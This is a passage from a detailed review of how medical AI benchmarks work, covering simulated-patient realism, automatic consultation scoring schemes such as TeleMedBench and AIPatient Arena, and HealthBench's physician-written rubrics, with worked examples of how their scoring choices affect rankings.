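Both MAI-DxO settings were cheaper and more accurate than o3 alone. The cheaper setting was only slightly more accurate but cut the cost by more than two thirds, so o3 had been ordering many unnecessary tests. A benchmark that reported only accuracy would not have shown most of this improvement. MAI-DxO also raised the accuracy of models from several companies by an average of 11 percentage points. These models are now old, and newer ones may need less guidance.

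Choosing between the two settings requires a judgement about what a correct diagnosis is worth. For 100 patients, the more accurate setting costs $478,700 more and yields 5.6 more correct diagnoses, or about $85,000 for each additional one. That might be worth paying to find a curable cancer but not to identify a condition that has no treatment. The dollar figures also leave out physical harm to the patient, so a biopsy counts the same as a scan at the same price, even though the biopsy hurts and can cause complications.

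The claim that attracted the most attention was that MAI-DxO is four times as accurate as experienced physicians, at a lower cost. This implies that the physicians got only about 20% of the cases right, which probably reflects the difficulty of the cases more than the physicians' ability. The journal chooses cases that are instructive and hard, and they come from many specialties, so no single doctor would be expected to know them all. A doctor with such a patient would normally look things up, ask colleagues or refer the patient to a specialist. A fair comparison with ordinary medical care would have to allow all of these.

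The selection of cases, like DDXPlus's altered disease rates, may favour a system that readily proposes rare diseases. Such a system could order many unnecessary scans in an ordinary clinic. The comparison therefore supports a claim about difficult published cases. Extending it to everyday diagnosis would require testing physicians and MAI-DxO on the same ordinary patients, including some with nothing seriously wrong.

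## How closely simulated patients resemble real ones

An unrealistic simulated patient can distort a doctor model's score. Clinicians rated AgentClinic's patient agent for realism, but a single rating doesn't separate factual accuracy from realistic speech, and a simulator can get every fact right without talking like a real patient.

### Seven properties of a realistic patient

Researchers can test at least seven properties separately:

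- Consistency with the record: the patient states nothing that the case record contradicts or leaves out.
- Relevance: the reply answers the question.
- Pace of disclosure: facts come out at a believable rate, some of them only after a direct question or once the patient trusts the doctor.
- Lay language: the patient uses everyday words.
- Emotion: the patient's feelings fit the person and the situation.
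- Stability: the patient remains the same person from the first turn to the last.
- Variation: patients differ from one another as much as real ones do.

An invented record describes a 58-year-old shop assistant with angina, chest pain caused by narrowed heart arteries. Her chest tightens on the stairs and the pain spreads to her left arm, but she sleeps well. She smokes 20 cigarettes a day, although she has told her husband she quit, and her father died of a heart attack at 52. When the doctor model asks whether the pain ever wakes her at night, the simulator replies that she has exertional retrosternal pain radiating to the left arm, smokes 20 cigarettes a day and had a father with a fatal myocardial infarction at 52.

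Every statement in the reply matches the record, so it passes on consistency. But it doesn't answer the question about nights, it mentions the smoking unprompted, and it sounds like a textbook. The patient mentions her father's death without any sign of worry about her own heart. Two turns later she asks what "cardiac" means, although she used the word "retrosternal" earlier. If ten other chest-pain patients in the benchmark answer in the same order and tone, the benchmark is in effect testing the doctor model on the same patient eleven times.

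Consistency is the easiest property to check, because there is a record to compare with. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026), a model grader judged 96.6% of 8,210 medical concepts in simulated patients' replies to be accurate. According to *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026), the most common problems with simulated patients are oversharing and too little variety in behaviour. *Honesty-Aware Multi-Agent Framework for High-Fidelity Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) points out that designers usually make simulated patients cooperative and truthful, although real patients sometimes conceal or exaggerate. One design goal in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) is that patients should not present as their own knowledge information that only a clinician would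 have. MediQ's pregnant woman, for example, states the average size of her red blood cells.

### The State Aware Patient Simulator

A simple simulator has the whole record in its instructions and can blurt out any of it. Liao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Interactive Evaluation for Large Language Models with State Aware Patient Simulator*, added several steps between the doctor model's message and the patient's reply:

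1. A language model called the state tracker decides whether the message asks a question, gives advice, demands a physical action, leaves the topic or ends the consultation.
2. If it is a question or advice, the tracker decides whether it is specific or vague.
3. If it is specific, the tracker looks for matching information in the record and copies it out.
4. A memory bank supplies the copied text, the rule for replying to this type of message, and the conversation so far.
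5. A response generator writes the reply from these three things.

The generator never receives the rest of the record, so it can't reveal it. The simulator distinguishes ten types of message. The table shows all but the opening and the conclusion, with invented examples for the woman with angina.

| Doctor model's message | Type | Required reply |
|---|---|---|
| Does the pain spread anywhere? | Effective question | The matching facts |
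| Have you had a rash? (not in the record) | Ineffective question | A denial, or "I'm not sure" |
| Where do you feel unwell? | Ambiguous question | A request to be more specific |
| You should have an electrocardiogram (result in the record) | Effective advice | The result |
| You should have a lung scan (no result in the record) | Ineffective advice | Agreement, or a denial (the paper gives both rules) |
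| You should have some tests | Ambiguous advice | A request to be more specific |
| Press on your chest | Demand | A reminder that the consultation is online |
| Have you seen any good films? | Other topic | A return to the medical problem |

The rule about vague questions makes the simulated patients less realistic, since most real patients would answer when asked where they feel unwell. Liao and colleagues accepted this because they had noticed that doctor models could extract more information by repeating vague questions, and they wanted to reward specific ones.

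The rule about missing facts is riskier. In one printed consultation, the patient has a lump on the ear that has ulcerated and bled for three months. The doctor model asks whether the lump has grown or hardened. The tracker finds nothing about this in the record, and the patient replies that there has been no noticeable change. That reply adds a new clinical fact that could make a cancer look harmless.

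To validate the simulator, the team took 50 real hospital cases and had GPT-4 play both doctor and patient. Human reviewers corrected the questions, answers and message types, which produced 4,000 test questions. The team then compared the simulator with other language-model patients and with people playing the patient. They scored replies on six measures, which were whether a reply gave the right facts, added other facts, revealed facts in response to an irrelevant question, denied things that were not in the record, asked for specifics, and returned to the topic. The simulator came closer to the human actors than the other language-model patients did, and its scores varied less than the humans' over a long conversation.

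These measures mostly check whether the simulator follows its rules, and software computed them from word overlap and keyword lists. The reply about the lump would count as honest because it contains a denial. The validation is therefore good evidence that the simulator controls disclosure as intended, but weak evidence that real patients behave this way. It didn't test lay language, emotion or variation.

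### What expert audits can establish

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had two physicians check the simulated patients in *GPAGENTBENCH-2K*. The benchmark uses 2,428 records of real visits to general practitioners, and GPT-4o-mini plays each patient with an assigned personality, level of language, quality of memory and degree of confusion. The team selected two conversations from each of 16 models playing the doctor, one with a standard patient persona and one with a difficult one. The physicians, who had 35 and 41 years of experience, read the 32 conversations alongside the records and answered three yes-or-no questions.

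Raters judged 96.9% of the simulated patient's turns consistent with the record and 93.8% realistic. They also judged that the patient kept to the assigned persona in 87.5% of the conversations, and they agreed closely with each other.

The physicians judged whether a real patient could plausibly have said each reply. A single turn can meet that standard easily, with a reply such as "yes, for about a week". But if implausible turns occurred at random, a conversation with five patient replies would contain at least one about 27% of the time (1 − 0.938⁵). The physicians also had no real conversations for comparison, and they judged pace and emotion only indirectly, through the persona.

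In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, fifty psychology students read dialogues in which either a person or GPT-4o had played the patient. Without a hint, they judged 68% of GPT-4o's dialogues to be human, compared with 78% of the human ones. Students who had read that computers tend to be formal and avoid "um" still judged 48% of GPT-4o's to be human. Clinicians might have done better, but like the audit, the result suggests that a simulated patient can look convincing to someone reading one dialogue at a time.

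### Measured against human dialogue

Measurements over many dialogues reveal differences that someone reading the dialogues may miss. In *PSI-Bench*, Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026) compared dialogues from simulated patients with depression to dialogues from volunteers and actors. They combined seven language models with two methods of building a patient, and used another language model as the therapist.

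| Measure | Human dialogues | Simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 18 | 64–319 |
| Words per sentence | 9 | 15–28 |
| Emotionally neutral messages | Roughly 30–50% at any turn | Hardly any after the first turn |
| Patients still telling a "stuck" story with little reflection | Over 40% throughout 16 turns | A rapid fall by about turn 3 |

The simulated patients also became positive too quickly, shifting from negative to positive messages by about the fourth turn. The therapist model may have sped up this shift. The findings held with a different therapist model, but both models could have had the same effect.

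Larger models did not reliably produce more realistic patients. With both methods of building the patient, the smaller of two related OpenAI models produced dialogues closer to the human ones than the larger model did. The method mattered more than the choice of model, so better language models alone may not make simulated patients more realistic.

Twenty mental health professionals also compared pairs of simulated conversations and chose the more realistic one in each pair. Their majority choice matched the PSI-Bench ranking 92% of the time. This is encouraging for the measures, but the test used only pairs at least four places apart in a ranking of fourteen, and the professionals agreed with one another only moderately.

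Depression may be an especially hard case. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, studied coughs and other respiratory complaints instead. They gave ten language models the doctor's turns, in order, from 21 transcripts of conversations with people acting as patients. Each model answered the 1,095 turns that had a human reply, at three randomness settings. The human replies averaged 12.9 words. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close, but Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 36.0 and the older Mixtral 8x7B 89.7. All ten models used fewer interjections and fillers than the humans and kept closer to the wording or meaning of the question. No model was the most human-like on every measure.

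*Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, which draws on the same collection, reports that the actors in these transcripts were resident doctors. Doctors know which details matter, so real patients may differ from the simulators even more than the actors do. The researchers also didn't check their automatic measures against clinicians' judgements.

Comparing simulated patients with different people may even reverse a conclusion. Compared with the doctors who acted as patients, the models expressed too much fear, disgust and sadness. But *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found simulated patients too formal and emotionally flat. Its comparison started from the recorded words of 150 real outpatients at a Chinese digestive clinic, though a language model generated the rest of its 591 cases. Adjusting a simulator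 to match the doctors could make it less like these outpatients.

### The average patient

Unlike these comparisons, *The Average Patient* (2026) isolates variation between patients who are equally ill. It uses questionnaires, mainly the PHQ-9, on which respondents rate nine symptoms of depression from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). It compares the answers of 17 language models, instructed to respond as people with mild to severe depression, with those of real respondents who had the same total score.

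Their hypothesis was that a model gives every symptom the level typical of the stated severity. For two people with total score t and answers X and X′, they measured diversity as

D(t) = the average of |X₁ − X′₁| + |X₂ − X′₂| + … + |X₉ − X′₉|.

In the invented answers below, everyone has a total of 18.

| Respondent | Answers to the nine items |
|---|---|
| Real person A | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 2, 1 |
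| Real person B | 0, 1, 3, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 0 |
| Simulated patient A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Simulated patient B | 2, 2, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 |

The real people differ by 14 points, seven times the 2-point difference between the simulated patients. In the actual data for totals of 15 to 24, this ratio ranged from 3.0 to 8.6, depending on the model. The simulated patients reported all of the first eight symptoms at least 99% of the time, while roughly half of real respondents with the same totals did.

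People faking an illness come closer than the models to answering "not at all" as often as real patients do. In a separate public study, 39 healthy students pretended to have post-traumatic symptoms in return for money off their tuition. They answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as genuinely injured students with the same total scores. For the models, the figure was at most 0.37. The student groups were small, but the difference is large.

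Adding a biography, telling the model that people differ, using a larger model and switching on reasoning all left the answers too uniform, but giving the simulator a real person's symptom profile restored half to two thirds of the variation in interviews. This suggests that benchmarks with detailed case records, such as AgentClinic, have less of this problem. Their patients' symptoms vary as much as the records do, but the patients may still all describe them in the same cooperative way.

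### What uniform patients do to a score

An expert who reads a transcript judges whether such a patient could exist. A patient with all nine symptoms at a middling level could exist, but the expert can't tell from one transcript that the next hundred simulated patients are nearly the same.

*Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026) found that simulated patients looked realistic individually but not as a population. Four inexpensive models completed a depression questionnaire 28,800 times as people from 120 demographic groups. Of the completed questionnaires that indicated raised symptoms, 97.3% satisfied a basic diagnostic rule. But average scores, on a scale from 0 to 24, were 2.8 to 5.5 points too high in every group that Keough could compare with survey data, yet a set of 14,400 completed questionnaires contained no severe cases. The design repeated the same short descriptions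 many times, which probably explains some of the lack of severe cases, but a benchmark built this way would never test a doctor model on the sickest patients.

Unrealistic simulated patients can raise or lower an average score. *The Average Patient* tested a program that interviewed simulated patients and rated their symptoms. On patients with real profiles, it got 96–98% of the symptoms right, while a program that always reported every symptom would have got 81%. Patients who had only a stated severity had virtually every symptom, so always reporting every symptom would have scored just as well. But these patients made the interviewer look worse at judging severity. It placed 20–26% of them in the stated band, compared with 42–61% of those with real profiles, mainly because the simulators overstated the patients' illness.

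Cooperative simulated patients probably raise the scores of doctor models. In *The Dialogue That Heals* (2025), GPT-4o-mini's diagnostic accuracy fell as researchers made the simulated patient more realistic, and the model gathered much less information once the patient stopped volunteering it. MedRoundsQA also found that accuracy depended on how the patient talked.

The largest effect may be on the worst cases. Suppose that 90 of 100 patients are forthcoming and 10 are guarded, and that two doctor models get these invented numbers of diagnoses right:

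| Doctor model | 90 forthcoming patients | 10 guarded patients | All 100 | If all 100 were forthcoming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 | 2 | 83 | 90 |
| B | 77 | 7 | 84 | 86 |

A benchmark with only forthcoming patients overstates both scores and puts A first. It also does not show that A fails with eight of the ten guarded patients, who may be hiding the most important fact. Adding another thousand forthcoming patients would make the score look more precise but still not reveal this failure. It is better to vary the patient's behaviour deliberately and report scores for each level separately, as *VeriSim* (2026) does with one clean and three "noisy" levels of communication.

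### When limited realism matters less

Simulators remain useful because the alternatives are slow and expensive. A patient actor needs training and can see only a limited number of candidates a day, while a program can run thousands of consultations overnight. Simulation is also safer, since no real patient is harmed if a doctor model misses a heart attack. Researchers can also give the same case to twenty doctor models, or to one model before and after a change.

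A simulated patient's answers may still vary between runs. In Keough's study, a third of simulated patients changed severity category when the same model answered the same prompt again. Lowering the randomness setting greatly reduced this variation with GPT-4o-mini but made no clear difference with GLM-4.7, so researchers need to repeat each consultation several times.

Limited realism matters least when the simulator affects both sides of a comparison equally. In GPAgentBench-2K, for example, Chen and colleagues kept the cases and personas fixed while giving the doctor models more and more types of action. When the models had to order tests instead of receiving the results at the start, diagnostic accuracy fell by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The test results came from the records, so the patient's manner of speaking probably had little effect on that drop. When the models had to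 question the patient, accuracy fell by 4.1 points, and that figure depends much more on how GPT-4o-mini plays a patient.

Even an unrealistic simulated patient can expose crude failures, such as a doctor model that never asks about medicines, repeats itself or fails to give a diagnosis. Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a model that copes with a clear and truthful patient may still fail with a frightened one who leaves things out. Realism matters most for claims about rates, such as how often a model would miss emergencies in a clinic or whether it serves less educated patients worse. Those rates depend on how often patients are vague, guarded or very ill, which a simulator can reproduce only if its designers have measured it in real people.

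## Scoring the steps of a consultation automatically

A model playing the doctor can reach the correct diagnosis after a poor consultation, so some benchmarks score the whole conversation, but expert scoring is slow. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2023) estimated in *LLM-Mini-CEX* that each dialogue needed ten experts to score it, and tried to replace them with ChatGPT.

### A bedside assessment adapted for language models

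The mini-clinical evaluation exercise (Mini-CEX) is a teaching assessment in which a supervisor watches a doctor with a real patient and rates skills such as interviewing and clinical judgement. Shi and colleagues removed physical examination and laboratory tests from it, which a text conversation can't include, and had experts revise the rest over three rounds. Their version has 23 pass-or-fail items on interviewing, humane care, and diagnosis and treatment, plus an overall grade.

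The team compared ChatGPT's marks with the experts' on 500 dialogues. On diagnosis and treatment, the marks agreed only 31% to 73% of the time, depending on the item, and ChatGPT's were usually too high. Agreement was mostly higher on humane care, and the team concludes that ChatGPT can replace experts in scoring it.

That conclusion is too strong. On the item about explaining things patiently, agreement was 99.4%, but the published figures imply that the experts passed all 500 dialogues, so a program that passed everything would have agreed with them 100% of the time. On handling emergencies, agreement was 87%, but ChatGPT gave credit in 72 dialogues and the experts gave it in only 7 of those. The ChatGPT of 2023 is long out of date, but high agreement can mislead with any model grader if nearly all the dialogues deserve the same mark.

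### A clinical pathway and a two-level record

Liu and colleagues, from the technology company Ant Group and Renji Hospital in Shanghai, based scores on a patient record instead of a grader's overall impression. They adapted clinical pathways, which set out the essential steps of care for a type of patient, into a version for language models that follows the usual stages of a consultation. A committee of clinicians checked this version and settled on six capabilities that a doctor model needs.

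The team applied this to urology with 45 fictional patients, each with a different common disease. The upper level of each patient's record contains broad categories such as symptoms, laboratory tests and examinations (mostly scans), and the lower level contains the individual items. One record describes an 84-year-old woman with bladder cancer, whose child noticed blood in the toilet. Her symptoms category has entries for blood in the urine, urgency, fever and difficulty urinating. The record also gives the correct treatment, the correct order of her scans and the number of rounds a clinician would need (seven).

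The scoring method, retrieval-augmented evaluation, uses the same record to answer the doctor model and to mark it. After each message from the doctor model:

1. A language model decides whether the message contains a diagnosis or treatment. If it does, the consultation ends.
2. If not, the language model assigns the message to a category, such as symptoms.
3. It extracts the particular item, such as fever.
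4. The software looks up that item in the record and returns the entry as the patient's reply. The item now counts as retrieved.

### Six scores for one consultation

In an invented case, a 48-year-old man has pain in his left side. His record lists four symptoms (pain in waves, blood in the urine, nausea, no fever), two laboratory tests (urinalysis and kidney function) and two scans (ultrasound, then CT). The diagnosis is a stone in the ureter, the tube from the kidney to the bladder, and the listed treatment is removal with a thin telescope. A clinician would need seven rounds.

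The doctor model asks the patient whether his pain comes in waves, whether he has a fever and whether kidney stones run in his family. It then orders a CT scan. In the fifth round it diagnoses a ureteral stone and recommends breaking it up with shock waves.

Liu and colleagues describe their matching rules in words, without equations. Written out in the simplest way, the rules give these scores:

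| Capability | Matching rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Information completeness | Retrieved items ÷ all listed symptoms, tests and scans | 3/8 = 38% |
| Behaviour standardization | Pass if the requests follow the listed order | Fail: no ultrasound before the CT |
| Guidance rationality | Retrieved tests and scans ÷ all listed tests and scans | 1/4 = 25% |
| Diagnostic logicality | 1 if the diagnosis matches the record, otherwise 0 | 1 |
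| Treatment logicality | 1 if the treatment matches the record, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Clinical applicability | Number of rounds compared with the clinician's | 5 against 7 |

A urologist would probably object to the missing urine and kidney tests, but perhaps to little else. Shock wave treatment is a standard alternative for many ureteral stones, and the question about his family was sensible.

### What the urology experiment found

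The eight models in the experiment are all from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. GPT-4 did best overall. It retrieved only 15% of the listed information and 25% of the listed tests and scans, but it got half of the diagnoses right. It averaged 4.0 rounds, compared with 8.4 for clinicians. The other models retrieved between 2% and 11% of the information and got 18% to 27% of the diagnoses right. None followed the listed order.

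GPT-4 recommended the listed treatment for only 7% of patients in conversation and 18% when it had the whole record, so poor questioning can't explain most of its treatment errors. The models may have known too little urology, or the matching may have been too strict. The sample is also tiny. The percentages fit a total of 44 patients, so in conversation GPT-4 matched the listed treatment for three patients and ChatGLM3, the top model on treatment, for four.

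The software probably lowered some of the scores. In one printed dialogue about the woman with bladder cancer, the doctor model asks about painful, frequent or urgent urination, and the patient replies that there is blood in the urine. According to her record, she has no urgency, so the software returned the wrong item. An error like this gives the doctor model a bad answer and makes its score less accurate. In the next message, the doctor model mentions nephritis, stones and infection as preliminary possibilities and advises an ultrasound. The dialogue stops there, apparently because the software treated these possibilities as a final diagnosis.

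Urologists and engineers checked each patient record in at least three rounds. Liu and colleagues report no comparison between the automatic scores and clinicians' marks for the same conversations, so nobody knows how often the two would agree.

### Fixed orders, unlisted questions and other specialties

The order of some medical steps matters. A doctor should ask about pregnancy before ordering a CT scan, and a simple urine test usually comes before an invasive procedure. But the right order often depends on the patient and the hospital. For a suspected kidney stone, many emergency doctors go straight to CT because it finds stones that ultrasound misses. The bladder cancer record allows a little freedom by accepting MRI and CT in either order after the ultrasound. A better rule would penalize only departures from the expected order that waste money or endanger the patient. The current measure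 also can't help rank the eight models, since all of them fail it.

As in MediQ, a justified question gets no credit if the record doesn't contain the answer. The instruction for sorting messages lists eight categories but not family history, so the question about kidney stones in the family has no suitable category.

The same thing can happen with tests. The woman's MRI and CT reports both advise comparing the findings with a cystoscopy, in which a doctor looks inside the bladder with a camera. Her record doesn't list cystoscopy, so a doctor model that followed the radiologists' advice would get no credit for it. Liu and colleagues also call urine protein an unnecessary test that models recommended, because it never appears in the reference lists. But the woman's routine urinalysis, which is on her list, includes a protein result, so the models may have recommended the right test under another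 name.

The benchmark covers urology well. Its 45 patients represent 34 of the 40 most common diseases in the hospital's urology department, which account for 96.8% of its patients. But each disease has only one patient, so the benchmark barely tests how a model handles different people with the same condition. The team recommends "minor" adjustments to the pathway for other specialties, but psychiatry would need large ones. No scan confirms depression, so there would be little to count for guidance rationality, and a good interviewer may delay a question about suicide until the patient is ready to answer it.

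### AIPatient Arena: points off for each failure

A scoring scheme can also list mistakes to avoid instead of items to collect. *AIPatient Arena* (Niu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this with simulated patients built from the hospital records of 437 people who had been in intensive care. The doctor model has 15 turns and may ask one question at a time. It then writes a summary, a diagnosis with its reasoning, and a list of drugs. GPT-5 marks the result in eight areas. Each area starts at 5 points and loses a fixed amount for every listed failure, up to a maximum.

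The table shows one of the published reports, for a 71-year-old man with chest pain and breathlessness.

| Area | Weight | Examples of what cost points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning | 0.10 | Asked again about his heart failure | 4.5 |
| Coverage of the history | 0.10 | Never asked about allergies or family history | 2.0 |
| Unclear answers | 0.10 | Left two vague answers unclarified | 4.0 |
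| Ethics and conduct | 0.05 | Ignored his fear and distress | 3.0 |
| Explanations | 0.10 | Said "palpitations" without explaining it | 3.5 |
| Summary | 0.10 | Left out when the symptoms began | 3.4 |
| Diagnosis and reasoning | 0.25 | Gave a plausible diagnosis that was not in the reference | 2.5 |
| Medication | 0.20 | Left out an important antibiotic | 4.1 |

Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives 3.3 out of 5.

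Some of the penalties are odd. A completely wrong diagnosis loses 1.5 points in its area, which lowers the overall score by 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375 points, so a consultation with no other mistakes would still score 4.6. One unsafe drug lowers the overall score by 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.1 points, the same as one major gap in the history. Clinicians helped to design the scheme, but few patients would consider an unsafe drug and a gap in the history equally serious.

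GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score of the twelve models, 3.76, and an older Qwen model had the lowest, 3.36. None of the twelve is among the strongest models of late 2026. All of them did well at asking clear questions and worse at covering the patient's history. GPT-5.5 omitted past illnesses in 93% of its consultations. Every model failed to follow up at least one uncertain answer in roughly 90% or more of its consultations, though following up would have been pointless if the record didn't contain the fact. The instructions also place these intensive-care patients in an outpatient clinic, which is slightly strange.

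### Process scores against outcomes

Niu and colleagues also calculated diagnostic accuracy, which ranks the models differently from the overall score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate, with 62.4% of diagnoses right, but its overall score of 3.51 was lower than the 3.57 of HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model that got only 49.5% right. Process scoring is meant to reveal such differences, but this is useful only if the process score measures something that matters to patients.

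Across individual consultations, the correlation between scores in any two of the eight areas was between -0.13 and 0.13. The researchers take this to mean that each area captures a distinct aspect of performance. But a fuller history ought to help with the diagnosis, so the scores for coverage and diagnosis should be related. The weak correlation may mean that the coverage score counts the wrong facts, or that GPT-5's scoring is noisy.

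In 190 cases, the conversation had produced enough information for a correct diagnosis. Diagnosis scores for these cases were 0.15 to 0.28 points higher than across all cases, while medication scores were nearly the same. Better questioning would probably improve diagnosis somewhat, although the 190 cases may simply have been easier.

Twenty medical experts rated how well GPT-5's marks on 120 consultations matched their own judgement. The median rating was at least 4.2 out of 5 for every area and model. This is more checking than the urology benchmark had, but the experts saw GPT-5's assessment while rating it, which makes agreement more likely. A stricter test would have the experts mark the conversations first and then compare their marks with GPT-5's.

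AIPatient Arena also tested its scoring scheme in another specialty, with the penalties unchanged, on 67 psychiatric inpatients from a Chinese hospital, most of them adolescents. GPT-5.5 still ranked first, but its coverage score fell from 2.48 to 1.44, and medication scores rose for all eleven models in this test. The order of the best models therefore seems to transfer better than their scores. Coverage may have fallen because the models took worse histories from these patients, or because the list of expected topics doesn't suit them. The patients' age and the translation from Chinese could also have changed the scores.

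### TeleMedBench: passing all three parts

*TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), also from Ant Group, sets a minimum standard for everything instead of using weights. It has 996 cases. The 579 public ones come from medical journals and from teaching cases for patient actors, and the 417 private ones come from real online consultations in China. The simulated patient has questions and worries to raise at suitable moments. The doctor model has to answer these, open the patient's documents, record its orders and referrals, and write a clinical note.

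Model graders and software then judge three parts:

- Clinical decisions covers the diagnosis, tests, medicines, procedures, referral and follow-up, and the model must pass every one that applies to the case.
- Consultation quality covers whether the model addressed the patient's concerns, avoided repeated questions and contradictory advice, and stated medical facts correctly.
- Tool use covers whether the model took the right actions in the software, and whether its records match the conversation and follow the required format.

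The consultation passes overall only if all three parts pass. This rule can give a very different result from averaging the parts. Suppose a model holds three consultations and fails a different part in each. It has passed six of the nine parts, so its average is 67%, but its overall pass rate is zero.

The table gives results on the public cases, in percent, with each model at its best-scoring reasoning setting. The averages are calculated from the three pass rates.

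| Model | Clinical decisions | Consultation quality | Tool use | Average | All three passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30.2 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 68.4 | 23.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 33.5 | 87.1 | 67.0 | 62.5 | 21.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.1 | 86.3 | 57.3 | 60.6 | 19.4 |
| Qwen4-Max | 36.2 | 88.0 | 35.3 | 53.2 | 11.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 14.7 | 84.2 | 71.3 | 56.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.7 | 78.2 | 12.6 | 44.2 | 4.0 |
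| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 43.1 | 36.9 | 4.6 | 28.2 | 0.4 |

Averaging the three scores puts GPT-6 Luna ahead of Qwen4-Max, because its good tool use makes up for its poor clinical decisions. Requiring a model to pass all three puts Qwen4-Max ahead. MiniMax-M3.1-Flash made the best clinical decisions of any model but almost never passed overall.

The overall rates are low partly because a consultation has to pass all three parts. If failures in the three parts were independent, GPT-6 Astra would pass 0.302 × 0.870 × 0.879 = 23.1% of consultations, which is almost exactly its actual rate. For the other six models, the same calculation comes within about two percentage points of the actual rate. So a consultation with a bad care plan was not much more likely than others to have bad records. Each extra requirement also lowers the score. A model that passed each of ten independent checks 90% of the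 time would pass all ten in 35% of consultations.

An all-or-nothing score therefore makes sense only if every requirement is essential, and TeleMedBench's requirements are not equally important. Claude Opus 5 made an acceptable diagnosis in 79% of the cases that needed one, compared with 67% for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5 failed overall mainly because only 17% of its clinical notes followed the required format, and the grader for that item does not check whether the note is true. The format matters to a clinic that feeds such notes into its records, but not to someone asking about a rash at home. Zhu and colleagues recommend reporting the three parts separately.

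TeleMedBench treats unlisted recommendations more leniently than the urology benchmark does. At least two physicians reviewed the reference plan for each case, and the graders accept clinically equivalent tests. They penalize an additional recommendation only if it contains a substantive error, so a sensible cystoscopy would not lower the score. TeleMedBench also has no list of required questions. A model gets credit for a good history mainly through the plan that follows from it. This allows different styles of questioning, but a model can also pass by guessing the right plan.

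Models that asked more questions tended to make better decisions but also more errors. Qwen3.8-Max asked about 23 things per consultation, compared with 13.5 for GPT-6 Astra, and had a 41.6% pass rate on clinical decisions. However, 8.8% of Qwen's consultations contained a misleading or potentially harmful medical statement, compared with 0.2% of GPT-6 Astra's. Qwen wrote only about twice as much, so length alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

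When the team graded the same consultations three times, 90% to 94% of them kept the same overall verdict, depending on the model. Repeating the consultations changed the overall pass rates by one or two percentage points, so GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-6.1 Sol, which passed 22.2%, could be due to chance. These checks show that the graders are consistent, but they could still repeat the same mistakes. To check for that, physicians would need to mark the same consultations without seeing the automatic verdicts.

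## Grading with physician-written rubrics: HealthBench

For HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, whereas TeleMedBench checks the same three parts of every consultation. HealthBench is static, meaning that the doctor model writes only the next reply to a fixed conversation. The model can earn points for asking a good question but never has to use the answer.

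### Conversations and criteria

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations in 49 languages. OpenAI created them with 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Warner and colleagues note that a language model generated most of the conversations, which OpenAI then filtered for relevance and realism.

The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public version of the test, reports that the criteria measure completeness (39%), accuracy (33%), context awareness (16%), communication (8%) and following instructions (4%). Context awareness includes asking for missing information, which is the focus of 594 conversations. Most of the score therefore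 depends on the advice a model gives, and only a small part depends on whether it asks for the information it needs.

### Scoring one reply

The grader, originally OpenAI's GPT-4.1, reads the conversation, the reply and one criterion at a time, and decides whether the reply meets that criterion. If criterion j is worth pⱼ points, and zⱼ is 1 when the reply meets it and 0 otherwise, then

score = (sum of pⱼzⱼ over all criteria) / (sum of the positive pⱼ).

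A response meets a negative criterion by making the mistake it describes. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that one conversation can therefore score below zero, and that only the average over all conversations is limited to the range from 0 to 1. The pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) limits each conversation's score instead. If a model scores 0.8 on one conversation and −0.4 on another, the first method gives 0.2. The second gives 0.4 because it counts the −0.4 as 0, which hides some of the harm.

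Inspect Evals illustrates the scoring with the example of a 45-year-old woman with diabetes who is about to start insulin and is afraid of needles. The criteria below come from that example, but the two replies are invented.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why she needs insulin | +5 | Met | Met |
| Explains how to monitor her safety | +7 | Met | Met |
| Addresses her fear of needles | +6 | Met | Not met |
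| Tells her to ask her doctor about doses | +4 | Met | Not met |
| Makes up clinical information | −8 | Met | Not met |
| Is too technical | −2 | Not met | Not met |

The positive points add up to 22. Reply A earns 22 − 8 = 14 points and scores 14/22 = 0.64. Reply B earns 12 points and scores 12/22 = 0.55. Reply A scores higher even though it contains a made-up fact about the patient, because points earned elsewhere can offset a serious fault. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) prevents this by listing critical errors that force the lowest mark, whatever else the model did well.

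### Agreement between graders and physicians

OpenAI also published 60,896 judgements in which physicians decided whether a reply met a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) report in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that GPT-4.1's verdicts had a macro F1 of 0.709 against these judgements. Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for "met" verdicts and one for "not met". A grader that always answered "met" would agree with 77% of the physicians' verdicts, but its macro F1 would be (0.87 + 0) / 2 = 0.44.

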